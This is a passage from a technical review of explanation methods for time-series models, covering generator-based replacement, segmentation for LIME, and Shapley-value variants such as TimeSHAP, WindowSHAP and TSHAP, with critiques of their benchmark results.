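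A generator produces the replacement values for the channel from the history of all channels before time a. The channel's later values are removed too, so the model can't use them to infer what happened at a. But the other channels keep their recorded values from time a onward, which the generator doesn't take into account. If two blood-pressure readings rise together, WinIT may pair a generated reading that stays low with a recorded one that rises.

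Leung and colleagues trained new models for Spike and State and added Delayed Spike, in which the label changes two steps after the spike. They obtained these AUPRC values with a window of ten:

| Explainer | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
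| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |

Delaying the label by two steps made FIT and both kinds of occlusion useless, while WinIT hardly changed. WinIT's score rose until the window covered three predictions, just enough to reach the delayed label, and then levelled off. Users have to choose the window size themselves, and computing time grows in proportion to it.

Feature occlusion scored 0.894 on Spike in the 2020 paper and 0.187 here, partly because of the measure, AUPRC. Only one of the 240 measurements in each series is the correct answer, so an explainer scores 1 if it ranks that measurement first and 0.25 if it ranks it second. Small differences between trained models can therefore change the average a lot, and feature occlusion's result did vary widely between the five training runs.

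On the hospital mortality task, removing the top 50 measurements per patient lowered the AUC by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with the learned masks of Dynamask, 0.073 with FIT and 0.067 with feature occlusion. This test faces the same problem as the explainers, since hiding one measurement leaves its neighbours in place. Leung and colleagues followed the 2020 paper and overwrote all later values of the channel with the last value before the removed one. They point out that this favours explainers that select early measurements, because more of the series is overwritten. They therefore added two versions of the test, one that stopped overwriting once the channel had moved by one standard deviation and one that fixed the total number of overwritten values. WinIT stayed ahead in all three versions, but the order of the gradient-based and occlusion methods changed.

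Replacing a measurement with a realistic value can still hide a real influence. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested FIT and WinIT on small artificial models with known influences. Neither method reported a false influence that ran through another variable or one that appeared only on unrealistic inputs. But both gave a score of zero to an input that the model used directly, as expected from the autoregressive example.

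### Swapping windows between patients

A generator is not the only source of realistic values. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, take replacements from other real series. Their method, TIME (Temporal Importance Model Explanation), explains a model's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. It analyses each channel in three stages:

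1. Replace the channel's entire series in each example with the series from another example, and record how much the model's error rises. If the rise is statistically significant, the channel matters.
2. Swap only the beginning or only the end of the series, and use a binary search to find the longest stretches that make almost no difference. Whatever remains in the middle is the important window.
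3. Shuffle the values within that window. If the error rises, the model depends on their order as well as their size.

TIME runs its tests in a hierarchy, testing a channel's window only if the whole channel matters. Sood and Craven correct for multiple testing to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

Swapping a whole window preserves the pattern inside it and removes most of the information that close neighbours would otherwise provide. The transitions at the window's edges remain unrealistic. In the autoregressive series, the jump between a value and one from an unrelated series is typically about three times as large as a normal step. The swap also breaks the links between channels, a limitation that Sood and Craven acknowledge.

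On 100 artificial classification models, each with ten channels and 20 time steps, TIME found 92% of the relevant time steps, and 5% of the steps it reported were false discoveries. The corresponding figures were 69% and 31% for LIME, and 79% and 21% for SAGE, a version of SHAP for whole datasets. The comparison rather favours TIME, because TIME assumes that the relevant steps in each channel form a single window, as they did in these models, while LIME and SAGE had to score every time step separately.

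The hospital experiment is more convincing. An LSTM predicted deaths from 76 channels over 48 hours, and TIME selected 31 of the channels, mostly with windows near the end. Sood and Craven then trained a new LSTM on the selected windows alone. Its AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for models trained on randomly chosen channels and windows. Because the new model learned from data that already had the other values removed, an unfamiliar replacement value can't explain the result. The result shows that the selected windows contain nearly all the useful information, but not necessarily that the original model used them.

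TIME needs series of equal length that are aligned in time, so it doesn't suit heartbeat recordings that start at arbitrary points in the cycle. It also assumes that each channel has one important window.

### Filling gaps from both sides

*Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* (Meng, Wagner and Triguero, 2023) adapts an idea from image explanation, where a generative model fills in the missing part of a picture. Its generator is a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden stretches of real series. A second network is trained to distinguish the completed series from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. Unlike the generators in FIT and WinIT, this one uses the values on both sides of a gap.

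The explanation is the smallest set of values whose replacement changes the predicted class. Testing every set is impossible, so the method cuts the series into segments and searches for a small group whose replacement changes the class. It then cuts those segments into shorter ones and repeats the search until each segment is a single time step.

To check whether the generated values were realistic, Meng and colleagues randomly replaced 20% or 50% of the values in each test series and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was higher with generated values than with zeros or noise on every dataset except one, a set of insect recordings in which zeros already stood for the missing 57% of values. They interpret higher accuracy as evidence of more realistic inputs. But accuracy would also stay high if the generator had restored the information that the test was supposed to remove, and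 the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

They then changed values one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how many had to change before the predicted class did. "LIME-G" is LIME with generated values instead of zeros, and the last column shows their own method using a genetic algorithm for the search.

| Dataset | Values per series | LIME | LIME-G | Integrated Gradients | Meng and colleagues |
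|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 1,296 | 645 | 592 | 349 | 89 |
| NATOPS | 1,224 | 823 | 819 | 446 | 128 |
| SpokenArabicDigits | 1,209 | 638 | 689 | 219 | 94 |

The new method needed far fewer values, but its search minimises this number and uses the same generator as the test. LIME-G better shows what realistic replacements contribute on their own. It needed fewer values than ordinary LIME on 11 of the 20 datasets and more on the other nine, so realistic replacements didn't reliably improve LIME. Most of the new method's advantage seems to come from its search.

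### Dependence on a second model

FIT, WinIT and the method of Meng and colleagues only query the model they explain, but each needs suitable data to train a generator. If the generator's output doesn't resemble a normal series, the explanation may attribute the generator's error to the model being explained. Meng and colleagues concede that their method is "upper-bounded by the performance of the generative model".

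The generator's effect on the explanations varies between studies. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced FIT's generator with the channel's mean or its previous value, the AUPRC fell from 0.15 to 0.03, about the level of the rival explainers on the harder artificial tasks. Nearly all of FIT's advantage there depended on the generator. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found that generators that filled gaps better made little difference to their final explanations.

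Zero is also a model of what a missing value would have been, though a very crude one. But a reader can easily see that zero is a strange blood pressure, whereas a poor generator can produce a curve that looks plausible.

Good results on an explanation test aren't conclusive either. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains series by regenerating whole meaningful stretches, such as the tall spike of a heartbeat. It compares three generators on artificial data by measuring how well the attributions predicted the model's response when the test removed each part. The first column of results comes from a test with realistic replacements, the second from one with unrealistic ones.

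| Generator | Realistic removal | Unrealistic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The order reverses between the two columns, but the diffusion model was also given less computation, which may have lowered its first score.

Menadjiev and colleagues also checked the Gaussian process directly and found that real values did not fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The deviation was between 0.23 and 0.40, whereas a well-calibrated generator scores close to zero. The same generator had produced the best attributions in their main comparison under realistic removal, so evaluating the explanations had not revealed that its uncertainty was wrong.

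## Adapting LIME: from fixed windows to detected segments

Realistic replacement values improved LIME little in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but these values are only one of the choices LIME depends on. *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) divides the problem of adapting LIME to time series into three questions: what the units of an explanation should be, how to perturb them realistically, and which altered series count as close to the original.

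### Windows that cut through an event

The simplest units are windows of equal length. In a series of 30 time steps, ten-step windows cover steps 0 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 to 29. If an event fills steps 7 to 20, these windows contain 3, 10 and 1 steps of it.

Now suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the whole event is intact and 0 otherwise. Replacing any of the three windows destroys the event, so only the untouched series gets a 1. Because all three windows affect the output in the same way, a linear surrogate must give them equal weights (0.25 each if all eight possible versions count equally). The window with one step of the event gets the same weight as the window with ten, and the map highlights all 30 steps. If the boundaries matched the event, the surrogate would give the middle segment a weight of 1 and the other two zero.

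Fixed windows mislead most when a model responds to a whole shape. If a classifier instead simply added up 14 equal values, the windows would get credit in the ratio 3 : 10 : 1, which is correct.

Guilleme, Termier and colleagues introduced LEFTIST, an early adaptation of LIME with units of this kind, in *Agnostic local explanation for time series classification* (2019). LEFTIST fixes the length and position of every segment in advance. *LEFTIST*, an implementation from the German research centre FZI, uses ten segments and 1,000 altered versions of the series by default, and lets the user choose between LIME and SHAP for the scores.

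*timeXplain* also cuts the series into nearly equal slices, but scores them with KernelSHAP. It warns that a slice's score is roughly the sum of the scores its parts would receive, so a long slice can mix influential steps with irrelevant ones. Very short slices create too many combinations to sample. The paper recommends using the largest number of slices for which the scores stay stable over repeated runs.

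Time slices are also the wrong units for some models. If a classifier uses only the frequencies in a series, removing a spike changes those frequencies, so the slice containing the spike gets a high score even though the spike's position made no difference. *timeXplain* therefore offers frequency bands within each slice, or the mean and variance of the whole series, as alternative units. Its experiments covered only time slices.

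### Letting the data set the boundaries

Schlegel and colleagues designed TS-MULE, a version of LIME for forecasting models, to place segment boundaries where the series changes. It offers uniform windows, windows that grow longer towards the end, and four segmentations that depend on the data.

Three of them use the matrix profile. It gives the distance from each stretch of a chosen length to the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series, after both are rescaled to the same mean and spread. Values are low for repeated patterns and high for unusual ones. The "slopes" method puts boundaries where the profile changes most steeply. "Bins-min" and "bins-max" divide the profile's range into levels and group neighbouring steps at the same level. If a step belongs to stretches at two levels, bins-min assigns it to the lower level and bins-max to the higher one.

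The fourth method uses SAX (symbolic aggregate approximation), which divides the range of values into bands and gives each band a letter. Each run of the same letter is a segment, so a heart rate that is low for three readings, high for two and low again has three segments. The algorithm starts with three bands and adds more until it has about as many segments as the user wants.

Schlegel and colleagues tested the segmentations by setting the highest-ranked time steps to zero and measuring how much the forecast error changed. They divided this change by the change from altering random positions. If the error rises from 10 to 16 in the first case and from 10 to 12 in the second, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A ratio above 1 means the explanation did better than chance. These are the ratios for four of the six segmentations, as Schlegel and colleagues presented them:

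| Data | Input steps | Network | Uniform | Slopes | Bins-min | SAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air, PM2.5 | 24 | Convolutional | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 1.24 |
| Beijing air, PM2.5 | 24 | Plain deep network | 4.24 | 2.11 | 3.43 | 2.58 |
| Beijing air, PM2.5 | 24 | Recurrent | 2.32 | 1.95 | 3.60 | 2.23 |
| Beijing air, several sites | 24 | Convolutional | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Beijing air, several sites | 24 | Plain deep network | 9.00 | 6.76 | 10.46 | 8.00 |
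| Beijing air, several sites | 24 | Recurrent | 7.67 | 3.97 | 5.71 | 4.15 |
| Road traffic | 72 | Convolutional | 2.43 | 3.39 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Road traffic | 72 | Plain deep network | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Road traffic | 72 | Recurrent | 6.55 | 9.29 | 7.38 | 7.34 |

Uniform windows did better than slopes in all six comparisons with 24-step inputs, but slopes did better in two of the three with 72-step inputs. Longer inputs may make uniform windows more likely to cut an event in the wrong place. But only the traffic data had 72 steps, so the difference could also be due to what the data measures.

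Schlegel and colleagues call these results preliminary but conclude that the new segmentations improve the attributions in most cases. That conclusion holds only if one picks the best alternative for each dataset and network after seeing the results. No single one of the five alternatives beat uniform windows in more than four of the nine comparisons. The ratio also ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation would get credit if removing its top-ranked steps made the forecast more accurate.

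LIMESegment's algorithm, NNSegment, compares short windows by their correlation. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg describe how it works:

1. Slide a window along the series and find, for each position, the most strongly correlated window anywhere else.
2. If the best match is the next window along, group the two together. If it lies elsewhere, there may be a boundary between them.
3. Merge neighbouring groups whose ratios of mean to standard deviation are similar, until the number of segments matches the user's choice.

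The user has to choose both the window length and the number of segments, and a poor choice can rule out the right answer. For example, two segments have only one boundary between them, so no algorithm can isolate an event in the middle of a series.

### What to put in the gap

LEFTIST can bridge a removed segment with a straight line, fill it with a constant, or insert a segment from another series. *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, by Neves, Folgado and colleagues, uses mean values.

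*timeXplain* compares five replacements for a slice of a series. The first is the global mean, which is the average of all values in all series. The second is the local mean, which is a separate average for each time step. The third and fourth are random noise, one with the global mean and spread and the other with the local mean and spread. The fifth is the corresponding slice of a series drawn at random from the dataset.

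The experiment covered 61 datasets and seven classifiers. To avoid favouring any of the five replacements, the test used real series that resembled the original outside an interval but differed strongly inside it, stretching or compressing them in time to fit. It then measured how well the attributions in each interval predicted the fall in the model's output.

The global mean and global noise did best for most classifiers, and the local mean did worst. The local mean is the average across the dataset at each time step, so if most series rise and fall at the same moments, it puts back much of the pattern the explainer was supposed to remove. The methods differed little in a second test, which added noise to the top-ranked steps.

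Although the global replacements performed better, *timeXplain* recommends real slices as the default because the resulting scores have a clear meaning. They show what distinguishes the series being explained from another real one. It also recommends computing the scores separately for replacements from each class and then averaging them, which almost always helped. Real slices work less well when similar events occur at different times in different series, because the scores then depend heavily on which series the method draws.

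LIMESegment takes its replacement from the series itself. It uses a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strong each frequency is at each moment, to find a frequency band that is strong throughout and varies little. It treats this band as the background and converts it back into a series. In a recording of a machine with a steady hum and an occasional knock, it would replace a knock with the hum.

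Not every series has a background of this kind. *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), an undergraduate project, extended LIMESegment to several channels and applied it to wearable-device data. The generated background looked plausible for stress and heart rate. For step counts, it included steps while people were asleep, and for a smooth estimate of the wearer's energy, it produced a jagged line. A wave also made no sense for the sleep channel, which can only be "asleep" or "awake".

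The explanations were also unstable. Every one changed when Richards added noise with a standard deviation one millionth that of the data. Noise that small is unlikely to have affected the classifier much, so LIME's random sampling may partly explain the changes. Sivill and Flach had tested their method only on fairly short series with one channel and no missing values, so the result shows the limits of this extension more than a fault in the original method.

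### Which series are nearby

LIME weights each altered version of a series by its distance from the original. This distance usually depends on how many units are missing, so removing a flat stretch of an ECG increases it as much as removing the spike.

LIMESegment instead compares the signals themselves, using dynamic time warping. This method matches each point of one series to one or more points of the other, in time order, so that the total difference is as small as possible. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 contain the same peak one step apart. Their Euclidean distance is √10, or about 3.2, but their warping distance is zero. A version of the ECG that has lost only a flat stretch therefore stays close to the original and keeps most of its weight.

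Warping is a drawback when a classifier depends on exactly when a peak occurs, because two series with a warping distance of zero can then belong to different classes. DIANNA, a software package with a version of LIME for time series, offers warping as an option, but its default is cosine distance, which compares series point by point.

Tran, Zhang and colleagues, in *InteDisUX* (2025), criticise how LIME samples and weights nearby series. Their first objection is instability. Suppose a series has ten segments, and each segment missing from a perturbed version divides that version's weight by ten. A typical random version lacks five segments, so its weight is 0.00001. In a sample of 1,000 versions, only about 11 lack at most one segment, and the total weight is about that of two and a half copies of the original. The surrogate is usually a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients,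 and with so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates and pushes the scores towards zero. They accept that LIMESegment avoids this problem through its warping distance.

They also object that many of LIME's samples lie far from the original, and that all of them may fall into one class. In a dataset of pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown, every altered version of one series stayed in the original class, and every segment scored zero. This outcome is certain only if the surrogate is trained on class labels. LIME usually trains it on probabilities, which can still vary within a class.

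Finally, Tran and colleagues point out that LIMESegment's three segments allow only eight distinct versions of a series, because the method always fills a given gap in the same way. A sample of 100 is therefore mostly duplicates. This does little harm by itself, since eight versions are enough to fit three weights and a constant. The larger weakness is that the explanation depends on a single replacement for each segment, whereas LEFTIST can draw many.

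### Scoring segments with gradients

InteDisUX avoids these problems by replacing LIME's sampling with Integrated Gradients, which scores each time step by adding up the model's gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline to the actual input. A segment's score is the sum of its time steps' scores. Because the method needs the model's gradients, it is not strictly model-agnostic.

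InteDisUX also uses the model to choose the segments, whereas TS-MULE and LIMESegment use only the series. It starts with many short segments of equal length and repeatedly merges two neighbours, choosing the merge that makes consecutive segments most distinct from each other without reducing the explanation's faithfulness. Tran and colleagues measure faithfulness by reversing the top-ranked segment in time and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls.

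They compared the method with three versions of LIME on 12 datasets and five kinds of neural network. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets. Robustness measures how well the explanations withstand a little added noise. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LEFTIST | 0.086 | 0.205 |
| Neves and colleagues | 0.110 | 0.274 |
| LIMESegment | 0.205 | 0.743 |
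| InteDisUX | 0.463 | 0.764 |

LIMESegment was more faithful than LEFTIST on all 12 datasets, and far more robust on average. Some of this lead may come from its small number of segments. The faithfulness test reverses segments, and reversing one of three alters a large part of the series. Noise is also less likely to change a ranking of three segments than a ranking of ten. The faithfulness test can miss an important segment if it is symmetrical, such as a symmetrical peak, because reversing it changes nothing.

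InteDisUX was more faithful than LIMESegment on every dataset, but it has an advantage in this test because it uses the faithfulness score to choose its segments. In a more informative experiment, Tran and colleagues kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only LIME's scores with gradient-based ones, which improved faithfulness on 11 of the 12 datasets. When they then replaced the segments with merged ones, without using the faithfulness score to choose them, faithfulness improved on only six datasets, though robustness improved on 11. In these data, changing the scores improved faithfulness more than changing the segments did.

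### Small changes to forecasts

A forecasting model returns a whole series rather than one number per class, so a user may ask about part of it, such as why the value for 3 p.m. is so low or what would raise the forecast's peak. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) argue in *PAX-TS* that TS-MULE can't answer such questions because it gives each segment a single importance score for the whole forecast.

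PAX-TS removes nothing, so it needs no replacement value and no segments. It raises or lowers the series slightly around one time step t and measures the effect on a chosen property of the forecast, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at a given hour. The new value at step i is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ · (1 + α · p · a)

Here α is the size of the change, between −10% and +10% in the experiments. The factor p = exp(−s · ((i − t) / w)²) makes the change fade with distance from t, and p is set to zero for points more than w steps away. The factor a is the smaller of xᵢ and xₜ divided by the larger, so values very different from the one at t change less. With s = 1 and w = 2, as in the experiments, a 10% rise in the middle of a flat series at 100 produces a smooth bump of 103.7, 107.8, 110, 107.8 and 103.7. The formula assumes positive values and leaves zeros unchanged.

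PAX-TS then divides the change in the forecast by the distance between the original and altered inputs, and averages the result over several values of α. With 20 input steps and six values of α, an explanation takes 121 queries. ShapTime, a method based on Shapley values, would need about a million if it treated each of the 20 steps as a unit, because it evaluates every subset of units.

Kreuzer and colleagues tested PAX-TS with seven forecasting algorithms on ten datasets and mapped how each input step affected each forecast step. On monthly rainfall, the most accurate model's map had diagonal lines that linked months a year apart. A much less accurate model relied almost entirely on the last month. Across all the datasets, models whose maps had full diagonals had an average error of 0.42 times that of a naive forecast, compared with 0.96 for models that used mainly the last step. These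 averages mix different datasets, so some of the gap may come from differences in how predictable the datasets were.

The comparison with other explainers is less thorough. Kreuzer and colleagues found that TS-MULE gave unstable, high-variance results, while PAX-TS and ShapTime always return the same explanation for the same model and input. But they illustrated the three methods on one financial series and did not score them on a common test.

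Staying close to the original series also limits what PAX-TS can explain. It shows how the forecast changes when a peak becomes 10% higher or lower, but removing the peak may have quite a different effect.

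## Adapting Shapley values: grouping time steps to make them affordable

Computing Shapley values quickly becomes impractical for time series, because each extra unit doubles the number of subsets to evaluate. GunPoint, a widely used dataset of hand movements, has 150 time steps per series. Treating each time step as a unit gives 2¹⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10⁴⁵, far more than any computer could evaluate. Grouping the steps into ten segments of 15 reduces the number to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a series with eight channels, ten segments per channel still make 80 units and about 10²⁴ subsets.

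Shapley value sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. A hundred orders take about 15,000 queries for 150 time steps and about 1,000 for ten segments, but the exact calculation for ten segments takes no more queries than that. Sampling can still be slow for a whole dataset. Serramazza and colleagues reported that SHAP took about 7 hours on one real dataset and 24 hours on another.

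Grouping reduces resolution because all 15 steps of a segment share one score. Opposite effects within a segment can also cancel. If the first half of a segment raises a predicted risk by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.3, the segment may score zero.

### Merging the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. Each time step is an event, such as a login, a payment or a change of password. In a sample of 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, the median length was about 139 events. With 32,000 sampled subsets per explanation, the scores were unstable, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 1.71 times their mean.

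TimeSHAP therefore merges old events before it computes the scores:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event and treat the two parts as two units. Their exact Shapley values take four outputs, with average values in place of a missing part.
2. If the older part's value is smaller than a tolerance, such as 0.025, merge all its events into one unit.
3. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and repeat.

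This reduced the median sequence to 14 units. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.98 times the mean, which is still large.

TimeSHAP scores events (all channels at one time step), channels (one channel over the whole sequence) and cells (one channel at one time step). To reduce the number of cell scores, it scores a cell individually only if an important event meets an important channel there, and it groups the rest. If two of 60 events and three of ten channels are important, TimeSHAP scores six cells and seven groups instead of 600 cells.

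In the fraud model, the latest event supplied 41% of the predicted score on average. In one sequence of 286 events, however, it contributed almost nothing, and the highest score went to a change to the account's settings four steps earlier. A login and a transaction followed that change, a pattern fraud analysts recognise as a typical takeover. The customer's age also scored highly, and a later audit found more false alarms for older customers. These findings suggest that the scores reflect the model's real behaviour, but Bento and colleagues did not compare TimeSHAP with other explainers.

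In *WindowSHAP* (2023), Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least, which is only partly fair. If a decisive event lies near the start, the older part keeps its high value until the split passes that event. TimeSHAP then finds the event but loses its speed because it merges almost nothing. The more serious risk is that old events with large but opposite effects can cancel out, so that their total falls below the tolerance.

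### Windows anywhere in the series

WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time steps anywhere in the series. Its stationary version divides each channel into windows of equal length. The sliding version moves one window along the series, treats the steps inside and outside it as separate units, and averages the scores of all windows that contain a given step. The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and repeatedly halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold. It stops when no score exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

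The dynamic version never splits a window if the scores of its two halves cancel. Nayebi and colleagues regard cancellation as an advantage because neighbouring steps often get scores of similar size and opposite sign, and they take a total near zero to mean that the window is unimportant. That interpretation is correct if the opposite scores are noise, but not if the model responds to both halves.

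On records of brain-injury patients with 62 channels and 120 hourly steps, KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory per explanation. WindowSHAP grouped the steps into ten-hour windows, which cut the computing time by 80% but still left 744 units, so it had to sample subsets of them. To compare methods, Nayebi and colleagues altered the time steps each method ranked highest and measured how much the error of three hospital models rose. WindowSHAP mostly matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, though KernelSHAP was slightly ahead in one of the two tests on intensive-care data.

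Grouping saves time only if it is done before the scores are calculated. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for industrial sensors, computes 44 scores, one per sensor or actuator, regardless of the length of the series. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the series grew, while scoring every reading and adding up the results afterwards became slower.

### What TSHAP computes exactly

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP* (2025), simplify the sliding window for series with one channel. They query the model with the full series, the replacement series, the series without the window, and the window without the rest. The window's score is

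½ · [(full − without window) + (window only − replacement)]

The same calculation gave the dog's face its Shapley value of 0.5. Two of the four outputs are the same for every window, so a 200-step series with a 20-step window that moves five steps at a time takes only 76 queries.

"Exact" in the paper's title refers to this two-unit game. A window's value can differ when the other windows are treated as separate units. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three segments are all intact and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Shapley values give each segment 1/3. TSHAP's formula gives each 1/2, so the three scores add up to 1.5 even though the output changed by only 1.

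A second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), joins consecutive windows that score above 10% of the maximum, scores the joined region again, and sets everything else to zero.

To test explanation methods against a known answer, Le Nguyen and Ifrim wrote the model themselves. Their program counts the cycles in two stretches of sine wave, adds the two frequencies and compares the sum with a threshold. The table shows how well six methods found the relevant time steps, and their computing time for 30 series.

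| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.614 | 0.946 | 533.99 |
| Shapley sampling, ten segments | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 |
| Occlusion, ten segments | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 |

Occlusion did almost exactly as well as Shapley sampling with the same number of segments, in a twentieth of the time.

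Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared explainers on five real datasets, using only one trained model, a fast classifier called MiniROCKET. They replaced the top-ranked 10% of time steps with zeros and measured the change in predicted probability. TSHAP's sliding windows had the best average, 0.213, ahead of LIMESegment with 0.196. But on a dataset of wines, random scores got 0.154 and beat five of the nine explainers, including TSHAP's sliding windows with 0.059. TSHAP's small average lead is therefore weak evidence that it explains the model better.

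Another weakness of this test is that it uses zeros as replacement values. Le Nguyen and Ifrim gave series of zeros to ROCKET classifiers for 49 two-class datasets, and in 42 cases the classifier was more than 95% confident in one class. They recommend replacement series on which the classifier is undecided, with an average probability near 0.5. In their artificial task, the attributions had a cosine similarity to the correct answer of −0.17 with zeros as the replacement and 0.91 with real training series.

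This comparison favours their advice because they defined the correct answer relative to the decision threshold. The replacement series determines what a Shapley value explains, and replacement with zeros reached 0.92 when the program instead returned the sum of the frequencies and the question was why that sum differed from zero.

### Changing the calculation or the features

*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) keeps individual time steps as units and adapts KernelSHAP. Its method, VARSHAP, replaces KernelSHAP's linear surrogate with a vector autoregressive model, which predicts several channels from their past values. Both methods fit their surrogates by least squares, so VARSHAP converges to the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP. Like KernelSHAP, it assumes that inputs are independent.

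For several classical forecasting models, Shapley values can be derived directly. In an autoregressive model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its replacement value. For example, if the forecast is 0.9 times the last value, and that value is 4 with a replacement of 0, its Shapley value is 0.9 × (4 − 0) = 3.6. This method requires the model's coefficients but no sampling.

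Their other method, Time Consistent SHAP, uses whole channels as units. It computes the channels' Shapley values repeatedly, each time holding a longer initial stretch of the series at its recorded values. A time step's score is how much the channel's Shapley value drops when that step joins the fixed stretch. For ten steps and five channels, this means evaluating 10 · 2⁵ = 320 subsets instead of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. On household electricity data, the method gave very different scores from VARSHAP, and Villani and colleagues did not run a test that could show which was better.

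*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) turns a forecasting problem into a tabular one. It collects a model's forecasts for many past dates and trains a surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees, to reproduce them from named features such as last week's sales, sales in the same week a year ago, the recent maximum, holidays and discounts. A fast algorithm for trees then computes the features' Shapley values for one date, a period or the whole series. Each feature has a fixed meaning, like the column "age" in a table of patients.

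TsSHAP recovered the rules of simple forecasters. For example, it identified the value from 52 weeks earlier as the main factor for a forecaster that repeats that value. But the Shapley values describe the surrogate, which became less accurate as the original model became more complex. For some classical forecasters, TsSHAP also has to retrain the model for each past date, so query access is not enough.

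### Eight ways to cut a series

If segments are the units, their boundaries may matter. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared equal-length segmentation with seven algorithms that place boundaries where the data change. These included NNSegment, from LIMESegment, and ClaSP, which trains a classifier to distinguish the stretches on either side of each possible boundary.

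The experiments used five datasets of gestures, eye movements, exercise and the brightness of stars, whose series had 150 to 4,767 time steps and up to eight channels. The four classifiers were MiniRocket, the convolutional network ResNet, a random forest and QUANT, which uses quantiles of the data. Shapley sampling scored the segments, replacing omitted ones with either zeros or values from the average training series.

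Papadeas and colleagues evaluated the attributions with two measures. InterpretTime corrupts the time steps with the highest positive scores, using noise or averages. AUC Difference combines deletion and insertion, and takes its replacement values from the average series of another class.

In most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation nor the replacement made much difference. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the alternatives, and they take no computation to find. Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method, but their published experiments don't vary that number, so they don't support this conclusion.

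There were three notable exceptions:

- With MiniRocket on GunPoint, AUC Difference favoured the average series as a replacement, while InterpretTime favoured zeros. In an example with the average series, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as InterpretTime corrupted more of the data, which breaks the measure's basic assumption.
- With MiniRocket on the exercise data, AUC Difference again favoured the average series. InterpretTime's preference depended on how it corrupted the data.
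- With ResNet on the star data, the segmentation mattered. Three algorithms produced very uneven segments there. They did worse than the others when the explainer used zeros and the test used noise, but better when the test used the overall mean.

### Dividing a score by the segment's length

Both measures rank single time steps, so each step needs a score derived from its segment's score. Suppose one segment has a Shapley value of 0.6 and covers 30 steps, and another has 0.3 and covers 5. If every step gets its segment's full value, the steps of the long segment rank first, and their scores add up to 18 instead of 0.6. Dividing by length gives 0.6 / 30 = 0.02 per step in the long segment and 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 in the short one. The steps of the short segment then rank first, and the scores in each segment add up to its Shapley value.

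Papadeas and colleagues present this normalisation as new, but WindowSHAP already used it in 2023. In their experiments it improved the results in most cases, especially for uneven segments in the eye-movement and star data. It makes almost no difference when the segments are equal in length.

The division suits a test that removes a fixed number of steps, because five steps from the short segment should matter more than five from the long one. It also assumes that a segment's influence is spread evenly. If a single spike accounts for the whole 0.6, its steps get 0.02 each and rank too low. The long segment as a whole still matters most.

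### Whether elaborate segmentation is worth the effort

The result is a good reason not to run a computationally intensive boundary detector by default. It is weaker evidence that boundaries don't matter, because most of the algorithms produced nearly equal segments on every dataset except the star data. The study therefore compared few boundaries that were very different, and where the boundaries did differ, the best method depended on the test.

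Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, found that detected boundaries helped under one condition. Their method first groups channels that depend on each other, then looks for changes in distribution within each group. They compared detected segments with the same number of fixed ones on data from an electricity transformer. The table shows how much the model's error rose in a deletion test, where a larger rise is better.

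| Channels | Detected segments | Fixed segments |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

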